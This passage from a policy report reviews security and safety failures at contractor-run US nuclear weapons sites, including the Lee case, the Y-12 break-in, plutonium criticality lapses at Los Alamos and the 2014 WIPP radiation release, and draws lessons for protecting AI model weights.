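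The operator, which ran the computers, and the government both had chances to prevent this. In 1986 the department's inspectors warned that users at one weapons laboratory could move classified files to the open part of a computer system without detection. In 1995 the main suspect in the W-88 case signed waivers allowing officials to monitor his work computer, but the FBI learned of them only years later. A single organisation in charge of both the computers and the investigation might have checked his computer much sooner.

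The prosecution went badly too. Lee spent nine months in jail before he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reported that the judge sentenced him to 278 days, one day less than he had already served, and apologised for how the executive branch had treated him.

### The Rudman report and the creation of NNSA

In March 1999, with the W-88 affair in the news, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate security at the weapons laboratories. A panel led by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months and concluded that the Department of Energy had the worst record on secrecy that the panelists had ever encountered.

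The panel had few complaints about fences and guns. Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for every armed officer. Its criticism was mostly about people, computers and paperwork:

- The department's backlog of background investigations had passed 120,000 in the late 1980s.
- One laboratory had given high-level clearances to more than 2,000 employees who did not need to see classified information. Elsewhere, staff had received clearances just to shorten their walk from the car park.
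- About a third of the 7,600 foreign scientists who visited the weapons laboratories in 1998 came from countries that the department considered an intelligence threat, and checks on visitors had weakened.
- The department had budgeted $3.7 million for counterintelligence in fiscal 1997 and spent only $2.3 million of it.

The panel traced many of these problems to confusion about who was in charge. Sandia alone had answered to nine security offices in the department. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, they always answered "It depends." In February 1998 Clinton ordered the department to reform its counterintelligence, but the laboratories did not receive the plan until March 1999. The panel also quoted a 1998 review that found no adequate way to penalise a contractor for poor daily security, short of ending the contract.

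Federal employees "fared far worse than the contractors" in Rudman's report, according to Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999). The lapses occurred at the laboratories, but Energy Department headquarters had ignored more than a decade of warnings about them. So the panel left the contractors in place and proposed that a new agency oversee the laboratories, either semi-autonomous within the department or fully independent. Congress chose the semi-autonomous option and created the NNSA later that year.

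The evidence for this remedy was thin. The panel compared the department with NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It thought both had respectable security records and called the comparison "a controlled experiment of a sort". But neither agency designs nuclear weapons, so foreign spies had less reason to target them, and NASA also uses a contractor to run one of its main laboratories. The panel itself said that reorganisation would almost certainly not be enough without a change in the laboratories' attitude to security.

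The panel also doubted that the W-88 information had leaked from the laboratories. Many people in the Defense Department and at private contractors had been able to see key details since at least 1983, yet investigators had looked only at the laboratories' bomb designers. The panel thought the full damage to American security might be impossible to know.

### Disks and documents

Los Alamos had another security failure in 2000, when two hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared and later turned up behind a photocopier. Rudman complained that the department had done little of what his panel had advised, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

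The department's harsh response caused problems of its own. The Secretary of Energy asked John Hamre to lead a commission on science and security. Hamre expected to deal mainly with the breaches and the crackdown, but he wrote in "Science and Security at Risk," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that he found a more complex problem that threatened the vitality of research at some of the country's best laboratories.

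In July 2004 Los Alamos could not find two classified disks. After that, and an accident in which a laser injured a student's eye, the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, some of it for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had created bar codes for them and listed them in the inventory. The laboratory's records were too poor for it to know that nothing had been stolen.

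A new company, part-owned by the University of California, took over Los Alamos National Laboratory in June 2006. That October, police answering a call at a trailer home in Los Alamos found classified documents and computer drives. A subcontractor's employee, whose job was to scan old documents, had taken them home. She was able to copy files because the laboratory had left data ports open on classified computers. The Energy Secretary removed the head of NNSA a few months later.

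Any organisation that lets staff handle portable media can lose some. Poor housekeeping caused the incidents in both 2004 and 2006. Housekeeping was mainly the operator's job, though federal overseers also failed to insist on better. Repairs were slow, and near the end of the decade Defense Daily reported that GAO still found weaknesses in how Los Alamos identified users, encrypted classified information and monitored its classified network.

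### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium, defaced it and hammered on its wall, but did not get inside. Y-12 was spending about $150 million a year on security and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

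The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a series of failures. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. Another camera showed the activists, but the officer using it did not notice them. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed maintenance workers were making the noise. The first officer to drive up told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked over to his vehicle to surrender.

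Guards can become complacent at any site, but the broken camera resulted from how NNSA had divided the work. It had hired B&W Y-12 to run the site and maintain its security equipment, and WSI-Oak Ridge to supply the guards. Neither company was responsible for making the whole system work. WSI-Oak Ridge raised many concerns about a new security system and in some cases recommended delaying it, but B&W Y-12's project manager classed many of those concerns as optional improvements and put them off.

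NNSA's local staff were responsible for overseeing both companies, and they received a daily list of broken equipment. But they told the Inspector General that they could no longer intervene, because NNSA had moved to a system that relied on contractors to check their own work. One official had been told not to examine how the contractors did their jobs. NNSA gave the site high ratings based on quarterly reports, which relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

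NNSA quickly suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and put the guards under the site operator. It also gave B&W Y-12 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). The guard who detained the activists lost his job within two weeks. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by POGO, a group that investigates government waste and misconduct, argued that he was the only person who had done his job. The Inspector General, however, criticized the first officer on the scene for letting the activists wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

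Soon afterwards, federal inspectors came to test the guards' knowledge. One of them found a copy of the next day's test in a WSI-Oak Ridge patrol vehicle, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. B&W Y-12 dropped WSI-Oak Ridge that autumn. In January 2013 NNSA chose a different company to run Y-12, but that competition had started before the break-in, so B&W might have lost the site anyway.

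### Hackers and recent lapses

In July 2025 hackers broke into NNSA through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. An unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) said no classified information was known to have leaked. The same flaws let hackers into hundreds of other organisations. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups, which had been exploiting the flaws since at least 7 July.

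The hackers also reached the Kansas City plant, which Honeywell runs for NNSA and which makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. According to ExecutiveBiz, the intrusion happened on 18 July, a day before Microsoft released the fixes. Neither NNSA nor Honeywell could have installed them in time, so it made no difference which of them employed the computer staff. Intelligence agencies that employ their own staff have suffered similar attacks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

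Ordinary carelessness also continues. The Department of Energy has recently taken up these cases with its operators:

- In August 2025 Honeywell settled a case in which people without a clearance or a need-to-know had received classified information at Kansas City (Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025)).
- That month the department also wrote to Livermore's operator about unauthorised items that people had brought into security areas (Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2025)).
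- In September 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) began investigating the operator of its Nevada sites, whose staff had processed classified information on unapproved computers. The operator had discovered the problem 18 months earlier.
- In July 2026 the department opened an investigation into a poorly protected classified computer at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads (Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC* (2026)).

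After classified material was compromised, NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, also warned the agency's own employees in December 2025 about spreading sensitive information (Salem 2025, *NNSA head Williams 'saddened' by compromise of classified info, according to memo*).

The Department of Energy's inspectors think nuclear material is generally well protected. But their fiscal 2025 review found that sites did not always identify their security risks and varied widely in their ability to detect attacks on internet-facing equipment. The inspectors also had far fewer federal colleagues than before. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found the same problem at NNSA, which had lost more staff than it had recently gained.

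### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The known cases are not enough to establish whether contractor-run laboratories lose secrets more often than civil servants or private companies do. A successful spy may never be caught, so any list of cases omits an unknown number of the most serious failures. The incidents also vary too much in seriousness to be added together, since they include both Fuchs giving away the design of an atomic bomb and the 2004 report of missing disks that had never existed.

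The number of cases also depends on how hard inspectors look. If the government cuts its inspection staff, it will probably find fewer violations, even if security gets worse. Agencies also count different things. Lotshaw (2026), in *GAO Urges DOD To Boost Risk Management At Agency*, reported that a Defense Department agency had recorded more than 800 security violations by contractors in one fiscal year. That figure isn't directly comparable to the handful of cases that the Department of Energy publishes, because it covers many more companies and probably many smaller lapses.

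Dividing responsibility between the government and its contractors made the Y-12 break-in more likely and probably delayed the discovery of Lee's copying. It had little to do with Fuchs's spying or the SharePoint attack.

### What protecting model weights requires

A model's weights would be harder to protect than a warhead design in at least two ways. A country that steals a warhead design still has to build the bomb, while a thief who copies weights needs only enough computers to run them. A laboratory can keep a warhead design on a closed network that few people use, but a company that sells access to a model has to load its weights onto many machines that answer requests from the internet.

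A government laboratory could avoid that last problem by reserving its model for government use, but the laboratories' current partnerships with AI companies are more open. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, while AI training and data sharing often happen in less restricted settings. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer.

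CSIS also expects that as the laboratories become harder to attack, hackers will turn to their partners. Each new company, university or cloud service gives them another way in. Mixing commercial AI with nuclear work is also dangerous because a government that detects hackers stealing AI secrets near nuclear systems might think they are preparing to attack the weapons, and retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would. CSIS recommends strict checks on who can use shared scientific data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Both would help, but they would make the partnerships less useful to the companies.

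Guards and fences, the laboratories' greatest strengths, would protect a data center against intruders but not against an employee with legitimate access. Lee's case is the most relevant here. The weights of a large model take up far more storage than his tapes held, so a laboratory could limit how much data leaves its network and investigate unusual transfers. These measures work only if someone monitors the transfers, and nobody noticed Lee copying files on any of the 70 days he did it. AI companies also depend heavily on foreign-born researchers, so an AI laboratory with strict clearance rules could lose some of its best people.

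In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such a system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. A laboratory contract provides all four on paper. At Y-12 the requirements existed, but the checking failed because NNSA relied on its contractors' assessments of themselves.

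RAND compares four ways of securing AI companies, and none of them is a government-owned laboratory:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required by law | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
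| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The second approach most resembles a laboratory contract, because in both the government sets security conditions for organisations that choose to work with it. Mitch and colleagues rate it below legal standards partly because it would not cover a company that does no business with the federal government. A government laboratory has the same weakness, because thieves could still steal an equally capable model from a private company.

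Some of the laboratories' protections do not require government ownership. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI companies more access to the government's personnel vetting and to government teams that test security by trying to break in. A company could use both without giving up its data centers, though under a voluntary scheme nobody could make it fix the weaknesses the testers found.

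## Criticality safety lapses at the Los Alamos plutonium facility

At Los Alamos, NNSA knew about weaknesses in nuclear safety for years before it insisted that the operator fix them. The problems centred on PF-4, the building where the laboratory makes the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. None of the events at PF-4 described here involved a criticality accident, meaning an unintended nuclear chain reaction. But by 2013 the laboratory had so few specialists in preventing such accidents that its director stopped most work in the building, and the restart took more than three years.

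### How plutonium starts a chain reaction

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a plutonium atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and about three new neutrons. Each of those may split another nucleus, escape through the surface of the metal, or be absorbed without splitting anything. Specialists calculate how many further splits each split causes on average, a number they call k-effective. The reaction dies out if k-effective is below 1, but at 1 it keeps itself going, and the plutonium is "critical".

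Adding plutonium raises k-effective, because a neutron has to pass more nuclei on its way out. A sphere loses the fewest neutrons because it has the least surface for its volume, while a thin sheet loses many. Neutrons that leave one piece can also enter another, so several pieces that are safe when far apart may be dangerous when placed close together.

Water makes a chain reaction more likely because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split plutonium more easily. It also reflects some escaping neutrons back into the metal. Plastic has similar effects, and so does the human body, which is mostly water. A person who reaches towards plutonium can therefore bring it closer to criticality.

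Workers cannot rely on instinct to judge these effects. A former NNSA safety chief described an operator who noticed that a liquid was approaching criticality and switched off the stirrer, which made things worse. A mistake usually causes a blue flash and a burst of radiation, not a nuclear explosion. At least 60 criticality accidents have killed 21 people worldwide, including three at Los Alamos between 1945 and 1958, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), part of an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation.

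PF-4's staff handle plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Before each kind of work begins, specialists must show in a written evaluation that it would stay below criticality even if something plausible went wrong, such as a fire or a leak. They then set limits, for example on the mass of plutonium or the size of containers, and staff post these on the glovebox. The limits include a safety margin, so breaking one (which the laboratory calls an infraction) does not necessarily mean a chain reaction is close.

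### Eight rods and a photograph

On 11 August 2011 a worker at Los Alamos National Laboratory wanted photographs of eight newly cast plutonium rods. They sat in canisters in two separate parts of a glovebox, with a loose metal bar marking the boundary. He was not authorised to use that glovebox, and he saw the posted limits but did not read them. According to *Management Concern* (2011), the laboratory's official report on the incident, he broke three controls by taking the rods out of their canisters, moving four of them next to the other four, and using the bar to prop some up for the picture. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the eight rods together exceeded the limit by about 25%.

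The project's lead engineer came in at about 2:15 p.m. and realised something was wrong. The rules required workers to touch nothing, step back at least 15 feet and call for help. Instead, she suggested he put the rods back, and he did. Technicians nearby went on casting plutonium, and some, including one who had been sitting near the glovebox the whole time, did not learn of the problem until managers arrived 20 to 30 minutes later.

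The criticality specialists took about an hour to get there. They walked ten minutes to a parking garage, searched it for their vehicle and then drove five miles. Doug Bowen, then the laboratory's top criticality specialist, told the Center that a manager called him about 90 minutes after the discovery, and that senior managers had delayed because they feared news coverage. The laboratory's report is less damning, stating that the operations centre contacted the specialists' office within about 20 minutes.

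Nobody seems to have established how close the rods came to a chain reaction. The Center wrote that a few more rods nearby would have caused a disaster. The laboratory found no hazard, but its specialists judged this after the worker had put the rods back, and its report contains no estimate of the hazard while they were together. Bowen thought the workers "got lucky", since nothing would have stopped them from bringing in more plutonium for the picture.

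The laboratory's investigators mainly blamed training. Each group certified its own workers, and a quarterly check could consist of watching someone move a single item correctly. This worker normally handled tiny amounts, had never seen a dividing bar like that one, and had watched colleagues cast all the plutonium in one place. The investigators found no time pressure, because the rods were due to stay in the glovebox for a month or more.

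The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that inspects and advises on defense nuclear sites, keeps inspectors at Los Alamos. Two of them noted in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending August 19, 2011* (Broderick and Davis, 2011) that the person responsible for the glovebox had not known about the photography. Managers called all PF-4 staff to a safety briefing the following Monday.

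### The specialists leave

The laboratory had already left many problems in its criticality safety programme unresolved. In 2005 NNSA found that the programme depended too heavily on individual experts and broke the department's rules. In 2006 the Safety Board concluded that the laboratory needed more than 30 specialists; it had ten. A manager replied that the laboratory did not consider an accidental chain reaction "credible". A year later, after the Board's staff raised concerns about PF-4's storage vault, the operator found that the amount of plutonium it had authorised there could have become critical. It closed the building for a month and created a safety committee, but in 2010 the department could find no record that the committee had ever met.

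The operator at the time was Los Alamos National Security, LLC, which belonged to the University of California, Bechtel and two other companies. After the photograph, NNSA's local office demanded corrections and tied part of the operator's fiscal 2012 incentives to criticality safety. Broderick and Davis's *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending December 23, 2011* described "meaningful progress" by managers by the end of the year, but the specialists then began to quit.

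Bowen said that 12 of the 14 left within about 18 months. *Lessons Learned in the Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (Wysong and Moss, 2017) puts the loss at roughly 100% and attributes it to a lack of confidence in management. This account deserves some weight because Wysong ran criticality safety for the laboratory and Moss was NNSA's specialist there.

Bowen also said that an executive from URS, one of the operator's parent companies, often told him that the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme and that the company could make more money by replacing the team with URS employees. The executive did not respond to the Center, and neither NNSA nor the operator addressed the allegation, which rests on Bowen's word. But a group of government experts had already reported in April 2012 that the specialists no longer trusted their managers.

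### The pause and the restart

The Safety Board's staff visited in May 2013, and its chairman sent their findings to the Secretary of Energy in July (Winokur, 2013). The operator had two full-time and two part-time qualified specialists, plus three part-time subcontractors, and thought it needed 17. It had no proper evaluation for 110 of PF-4's 419 operations with plutonium and similar materials. Workers tended to follow the posted signs instead of the written procedures, though some of the signs were unclear. The safety calculation for one storage area assumed that nothing in it would slow neutrons down, but no rule kept out materials that do, such as plastic, which staff commonly used for packaging.

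PF-4 had 15 infractions in the first half of 2013, as many as in all of 2012. Federal staff spotted six of the 15, which suggested the workers themselves were not alert enough.

Four federal experts took their concerns to Neile Miller, then the acting head of NNSA. Miller recalled in the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) that she phoned the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, and urged him to shut down plutonium operations immediately. She said he was reluctant at first because he thought the laboratory could fix the problems while it kept working. He ordered the pause on 27 June 2013. In a letter to the Safety Board, NNSA (2013) described the pause more mildly, as a precaution the director took in response to shared concerns.

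Staff then reviewed about 300 operations one at a time, checking that each procedure included the right limits and that workers could follow it as written. The shortage of specialists caused delays, so the operator borrowed some from other laboratories and brought back retirees. Some work with small amounts of plutonium restarted within months. About two-thirds of PF-4's work was running again after a year, according to *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations* (Jacobson, 2014).

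The riskier work took much longer to restart. NNSA had told the Safety Board that the laboratory would write new evaluations before restarting this work, and the Board objected when it learned that the laboratory would not (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2014). The main series of restarts ended in September 2016, more than three years after the pause began. NNSA said that everything was running by late 2016, but a laboratory memo in June 2017 listed PF-4 as 96% operational, with one process still to restart.

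During the pause, the laboratory missed 29 planned tests of cores from existing warheads and produced no new cores fit for use in a weapon. In August 2015, NNSA formally cited the operator for one violation of the most serious kind and five lesser ones. *DOE Issues Preliminary Notice of Violation to LANS* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reports that the notice quoted a 2011 internal review that accused managers of "band-aid solutions". NNSA proposed no fine because it had already cut the operator's fee.

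The laboratory and NNSA objected to the Center's investigation. In a memo quoted in *LANL defends plutonium facility after critical report* (DeRoma, 2017), the laboratory cited 17 successful outside assessments since 2013. NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, replied that no department facility had suffered a criticality accident in nearly 40 years, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Klotz Responds To Center For Public Integrity's Series On Safety Culture*. That is true and important, but such accidents are so rare that a laboratory with poor safety could avoid one for decades.

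The department's own annual review found in February 2017 that Los Alamos was the only one of 24 nuclear sites that did not meet expectations for criticality safety. In the previous year, Los Alamos had broken the industry's rules three times as often as the other 23 sites combined. It was also still short of specialists. The Las Vegas Review-Journal cited a Safety Board report for the 2017 figures below.

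| Date | Criticality specialists | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 | More than 30 |
| Mid-2013 | 2 full-time, 2 part-time | 17 |
| February 2017 | 10 | 27 |

The operator itself estimated the need in 2013, and the Safety Board gave the other two estimates.

### Events under Triad

Triad took over in November 2018, when PF-4 was under growing pressure to produce. The laboratory was making three or four plutonium cores a year in 2017, none for use in weapons, and Congress wanted it to be able to make 80 a year by 2027. In *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium “Pit” Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against core production, puts planned spending on that work at Los Alamos at $1.7 billion for fiscal 2026, up 15%.

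The Department of Energy's *Assessment of the Triad National Security, LLC Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* (2021) concluded that the criticality programme had "significantly improved" under Triad. The review ended in January 2021, and on 11 February staff again put more nuclear material in one place than the posted limit allowed. Nuclear Watch New Mexico reported that NNSA later cited Triad for five violations connected with this and three other events at PF-4 that year.

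In May 2026, workers found a smaller infraction in a glovebox limited to containers totalling 6.6 litres, with none larger than 2.2 litres. The total was slightly over, at 6.62 litres, but one container was 2.84 litres. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), earlier inspections had missed the problem for about two months. The laboratory put the infraction in the lowest risk category.

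Soon afterwards, other workers thought a glovebox contained too much material. They stopped and called for help, as the workers in 2011 should have done. Specialists found that the amount was safe and the sign was out of date. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's inspectors praised the workers for pausing, but in the same report they described numerous electrical safety problems across the laboratory over the previous six months. In March 2026 Triad had also paused all infrastructure work around PF-4 because of failures in training and work control.

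In June 2026 a fire broke out in a PF-4 glovebox during a furnace test with non-nuclear material. It was the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, and most of the building's gloveboxes lack the required automatic fire suppression, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). In March 2014 the laboratory identified a possible gap in its safety analysis because firefighting water entering a glovebox might start a chain reaction.

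Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to speed up production. The events of 2026 do not prove that faster production caused any particular lapse, but federal oversight is declining as the work speeds up. In May 2026 NNSA's field office, which oversees Triad, had only about 75% of the federal staff it was supposed to have and expected to lose more. The Safety Board has also complained that its inspectors face limits on their access to defense nuclear sites during the increase in production, according to *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (Nuclear Newswire, 2026).

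### How much the contract was to blame

Several of PF-4's problems could have arisen under any operator. Criticality specialists are scarce, and a new one at Los Alamos takes about 18 months to qualify and three to five years to become fully effective. Government employees could also have ignored a sign or certified a colleague too easily. Congress would presumably have wanted the same number of cores from a laboratory staffed by civil servants.

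The department's contract offered the operator millions of dollars for meeting production deadlines, and the Center concluded that safety often came second. But these bonuses are a poor explanation for the 2011 incident, because the photograph had nothing to do with a deadline and the department also offered a bonus for meeting basic criticality standards. The production bonuses may help explain why the operator left so many evaluations unfinished for years. Bowen's story about URS, if accurate, describes a conflict of interest that a government-run laboratory would not have had.

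The slow federal response is easier to connect to the contractor-operated arrangement. NNSA knew from 2005 that the criticality safety programme broke the rules, yet the operator pushed back its promised completion date from 2007 to 2008, then to 2010 and 2011. Winokur blamed flaws in both federal oversight and the operator's system for checking itself. NNSA commissioned a study of why it and the laboratory had waited so long to act. However, federal staff independent of the operator found many of the infractions in 2013 and pushed for the pause, and a government-run laboratory would still have needed outsiders like them.

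Other laboratories did better under the same kind of contract. *DNFSB Receives NNSA Criticality Safety Update for FY15* (Tabirian, 2016) reports that NNSA judged the criticality programmes at Livermore and Sandia successful in fiscal 2015, while those at Los Alamos, Y-12 and the Savannah River Site needed to improve. Livermore's operator shared several parent companies with Los Alamos's. The contract alone cannot explain what happened at PF-4, though Los Alamos had a harder job because it was the only site that made plutonium cores.

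## The 2014 radiation release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

On 14 February 2014, while Los Alamos was still restarting its plutonium building, a drum of the laboratory's old waste burst in an underground repository in south-eastern New Mexico. A small amount of plutonium and americium escaped into the open air, and the repository stopped taking waste for nearly three years. The drum burst because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with wheat-based cat litter when they should have used mineral litter. Three companies and two federal offices had some responsibility for catching the mistake, but none did.

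### From Los Alamos to the repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, or WIPP, is a set of rooms mined in a salt formation more than 2,000 feet below the desert near Carlsbad. It takes transuranic waste, which contains elements heavier than uranium, mostly plutonium. Much of it is ordinary material, such as gloves, tools, rags and chemical residues from nuclear weapons work. WIPP opened in 1999 and is the only deep repository for American defence waste, so weapons sites across the country depend on it (GAO, *Nuclear Waste*, 2016).

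Los Alamos National Security, LLC, which then operated the laboratory, was responsible for the laboratory's waste and wrote the procedures for handling it. A subcontractor, EnergySolutions, opened the old drums and repacked them. Nuclear Waste Partnership LLC, which then operated WIPP, certified on the government's behalf that each drum met the rules for disposal and later placed it underground.

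The two operators answered to different parts of the Department of Energy. NNSA's field office supervised the laboratory, while the Carlsbad Field Office, part of the department's cleanup programme, supervised WIPP. But the engineering company URS owned part of both operators.

### An oxidiser and a fuel in the same drum

The waste came from the 1970s and 1980s, when Los Alamos used nitric acid to recover plutonium from scrap, leaving nitrate salts contaminated with radioactive metals. Nitrates are oxidisers, which can supply oxygen to a fire, but they are much less dangerous if nothing in the drum can burn.

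Some of the old drums also contained acidic liquid. WIPP does not accept loose liquid, so the workers had to neutralise the acid and soak it up. Clay cat litter would have been a good choice because clay does not burn, but the workers used sWheat Scoop, a wheat litter that can act as a fuel. They neutralised the acid with triethanolamine, which is also organic. The Department of Energy's technical assessment team, made up of scientists from several national laboratories, concluded that these ingredients were incompatible and that their arrangement inside the drum also mattered (Department of Energy, 2015).

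Chemical reactions generally speed up as they get hotter, so a mixture that makes heat faster than its container can lose it keeps getting hotter and reacting faster. Damp hay stored in a barn sometimes catches fire this way. In WIPP drum 68660, the reactions also produced gas, which eventually forced the lid off. Hot material sprayed out and reacted with the air or other materials in the room, starting a fire.

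The team's experiments showed that several mixtures of nitrate salt, wheat litter and related chemicals could self-heat at temperatures below 100°C. According to WFAE (2015), the team's computer model was consistent with a drum bursting 70 days after it was packed, which puts the packing in early December 2013.

The team did not fully explain why this particular drum burst. The department's *WIPP TAT Fact Sheet* notes that nobody had fully documented how workers treated its contents. Experiments at Los Alamos found that a runaway reaction needed roughly 160°C, far hotter than the repository, so something had to warm the mixture first. Pressure may have been important. Savannah River National Laboratory (2022) modelled similar drums and predicted no runaway at WIPP's usual temperatures as long as gas could escape, but what caused pressure to build up in drum 68660 remained unknown.

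Los Alamos had packed nearly 700 drums with nitrate salts and organic litter. About 500 were already at WIPP, more than 100 went to a commercial site in Texas, and about 60 were still at the laboratory. Only drum 68660 is known to have burst, which suggests that the risk from any single drum was low, but also shows how a dangerous procedure could look safe for more than a year.

### How the wheat got into the procedure

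In 2012 specialists working for the waste certification programme at Carlsbad advised Los Alamos to use a mineral absorbent, either clay cat litter or zeolite, for its nitrate salts. Earlier tests had shown that enough zeolite would stop the salts from acting as an oxidiser.

Later that year Los Alamos revised its repacking procedure, and the new version specified an *organic* absorbent. The change may have started as a slip, since "an inorganic" and "an organic" sound so alike. The workers followed the procedure, so an inspector who checked the drums against it would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, someone had to compare the procedure with the specialists' advice, or know enough chemistry to question mixing a wheat-based absorbent with nitrates.

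The department's Inspector General reported in September 2014 that Los Alamos had departed from the specialists' guidance and had not properly documented, reviewed or approved the change. After a wildfire came close to the laboratory's waste in 2011, the department and New Mexico had agreed that the laboratory would ship out the most exposed drums by June 2014. That deadline gave people a reason not to stop the work and ask questions, though it does not explain how the wrong word got into the procedure.

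After the procedure changed, each organisation could assume that another had already checked the chemistry:

| Organisation | Its job | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| EnergySolutions | Repack the drums | The laboratory's written procedure |
| Los Alamos National Security | Make the procedure safe and legal | An internal review that missed the error |
| NNSA's field office | Supervise the laboratory | The laboratory's internal review |
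| Nuclear Waste Partnership | Certify the drums for disposal | Records from Los Alamos, plus tests |
| Carlsbad Field Office | Supervise certification and WIPP | The certification |

The tests did not make up for the weak records. X-rays can show liquid or a forbidden object inside a drum, but not whether an absorbent such as cat litter will react with the waste around it. The certifiers therefore needed accurate information about what Los Alamos had added, but the people supplying it did not realise that the litter mattered.

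The department published its investigation of the drum in April 2015 and named two root causes. First, Los Alamos National Security failed to understand and follow its hazardous waste permit and the controls Carlsbad had told it to use. Second, the two federal field offices failed to make sure that the laboratory's procedures included suitable safety controls and were rigorously reviewed.

NNSA had known about the problems in the plutonium building for years. Before the 2014 release, by contrast, the specialists who understood the danger had given the right advice but apparently did not know that Los Alamos had stopped following it. A laboratory staffed by civil servants could have made the same typing mistake, but dividing the work between two operators and two federal offices created more places where the advice could get lost. The overlap in ownership may have made the certifiers less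 independent, but the mistake is easy to explain without it.

### The alarm and the leak

A radiation monitor in the mine set off an alarm at 11:14 p.m., and the ventilation system automatically switched to filtering the mine's air before releasing it. Nobody was underground, and 11 people were working on the surface.

The response was slow. At 11:42 p.m. the control room operator disabled the only monitor in service underground because it seemed to be malfunctioning, possibly with a clogged filter. This left the site without live readings. Staff did not measure the overnight air samples until 7:15 the next morning, and two hours later they learned that radioactive particles had got past the filters. At 9:34 a.m., more than ten hours after the alarm, managers told people on the site to shelter, according to the Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot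 Plant* (2014).

The particles had escaped through a bypass around the filters. Air normally took this route, and in an emergency two large flaps called dampers closed it off. But the dampers did not seal completely, and their design allowed up to 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute to leak past, compared with the 60,000 that the fan moved through the filters. The samples suggest a leak of about that size or smaller, since alpha radiation measured after the filters was about 0.6% of the level before them.

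That day, 153 people worked on the surface, including some who arrived after the alarm. The site tested about 150 people, and by late March it had found signs of internal contamination in 21 of them. The investigators' summary gives no individual doses, but it puts the release below the department's limit for workers of 5,000 millirem a year and the federal air standard for the public of 10 millirem a year. Natural sources give the average American about 300 millirem a year. An independent monitoring station about 0.6 miles from the site also detected a small release, but the levels outside were well below those that would endanger the public.

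The dampers leaked because nobody had treated them as safety equipment. WIPP's 2008 safety analysis assumed that regular inspections of the mine would prevent a major roof collapse, so the site needed to plan only for smaller releases underground. On that reasoning, the filters and dampers did not have to meet the nuclear industry's ventilation code. The site could have removed the bypass when it later installed bigger fans, but it left the bypass in place.

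Later versions of the analysis were weaker still. The latest had dropped 15 of the 22 accidents it was supposed to consider, without a clear justification. The operator had removed one of these, a roof fall in a room in use, by mistake. The Carlsbad Field Office reviewed the document and did not notice the mistake. In 2009, headquarters had delegated the power to approve such documents, so it no longer checked them before approval.

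The investigators who examined the leak could not enter the mine, and they wrongly presumed that a falling roof or a loose roof bolt had punctured a container. Their findings about the ventilation still hold, because the dampers would have leaked regardless of what opened the drum. They blamed managers at Nuclear Waste Partnership and the Carlsbad Field Office for failing to understand and control the radiological hazard. The eight contributing causes they identified included poor maintenance, a weak radiation protection programme, a confused emergency response, and ineffective oversight by the Carlsbad office and headquarters. In a 2012 survey, staff had already said they were reluctant to report problems to management.

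### Closure and cost

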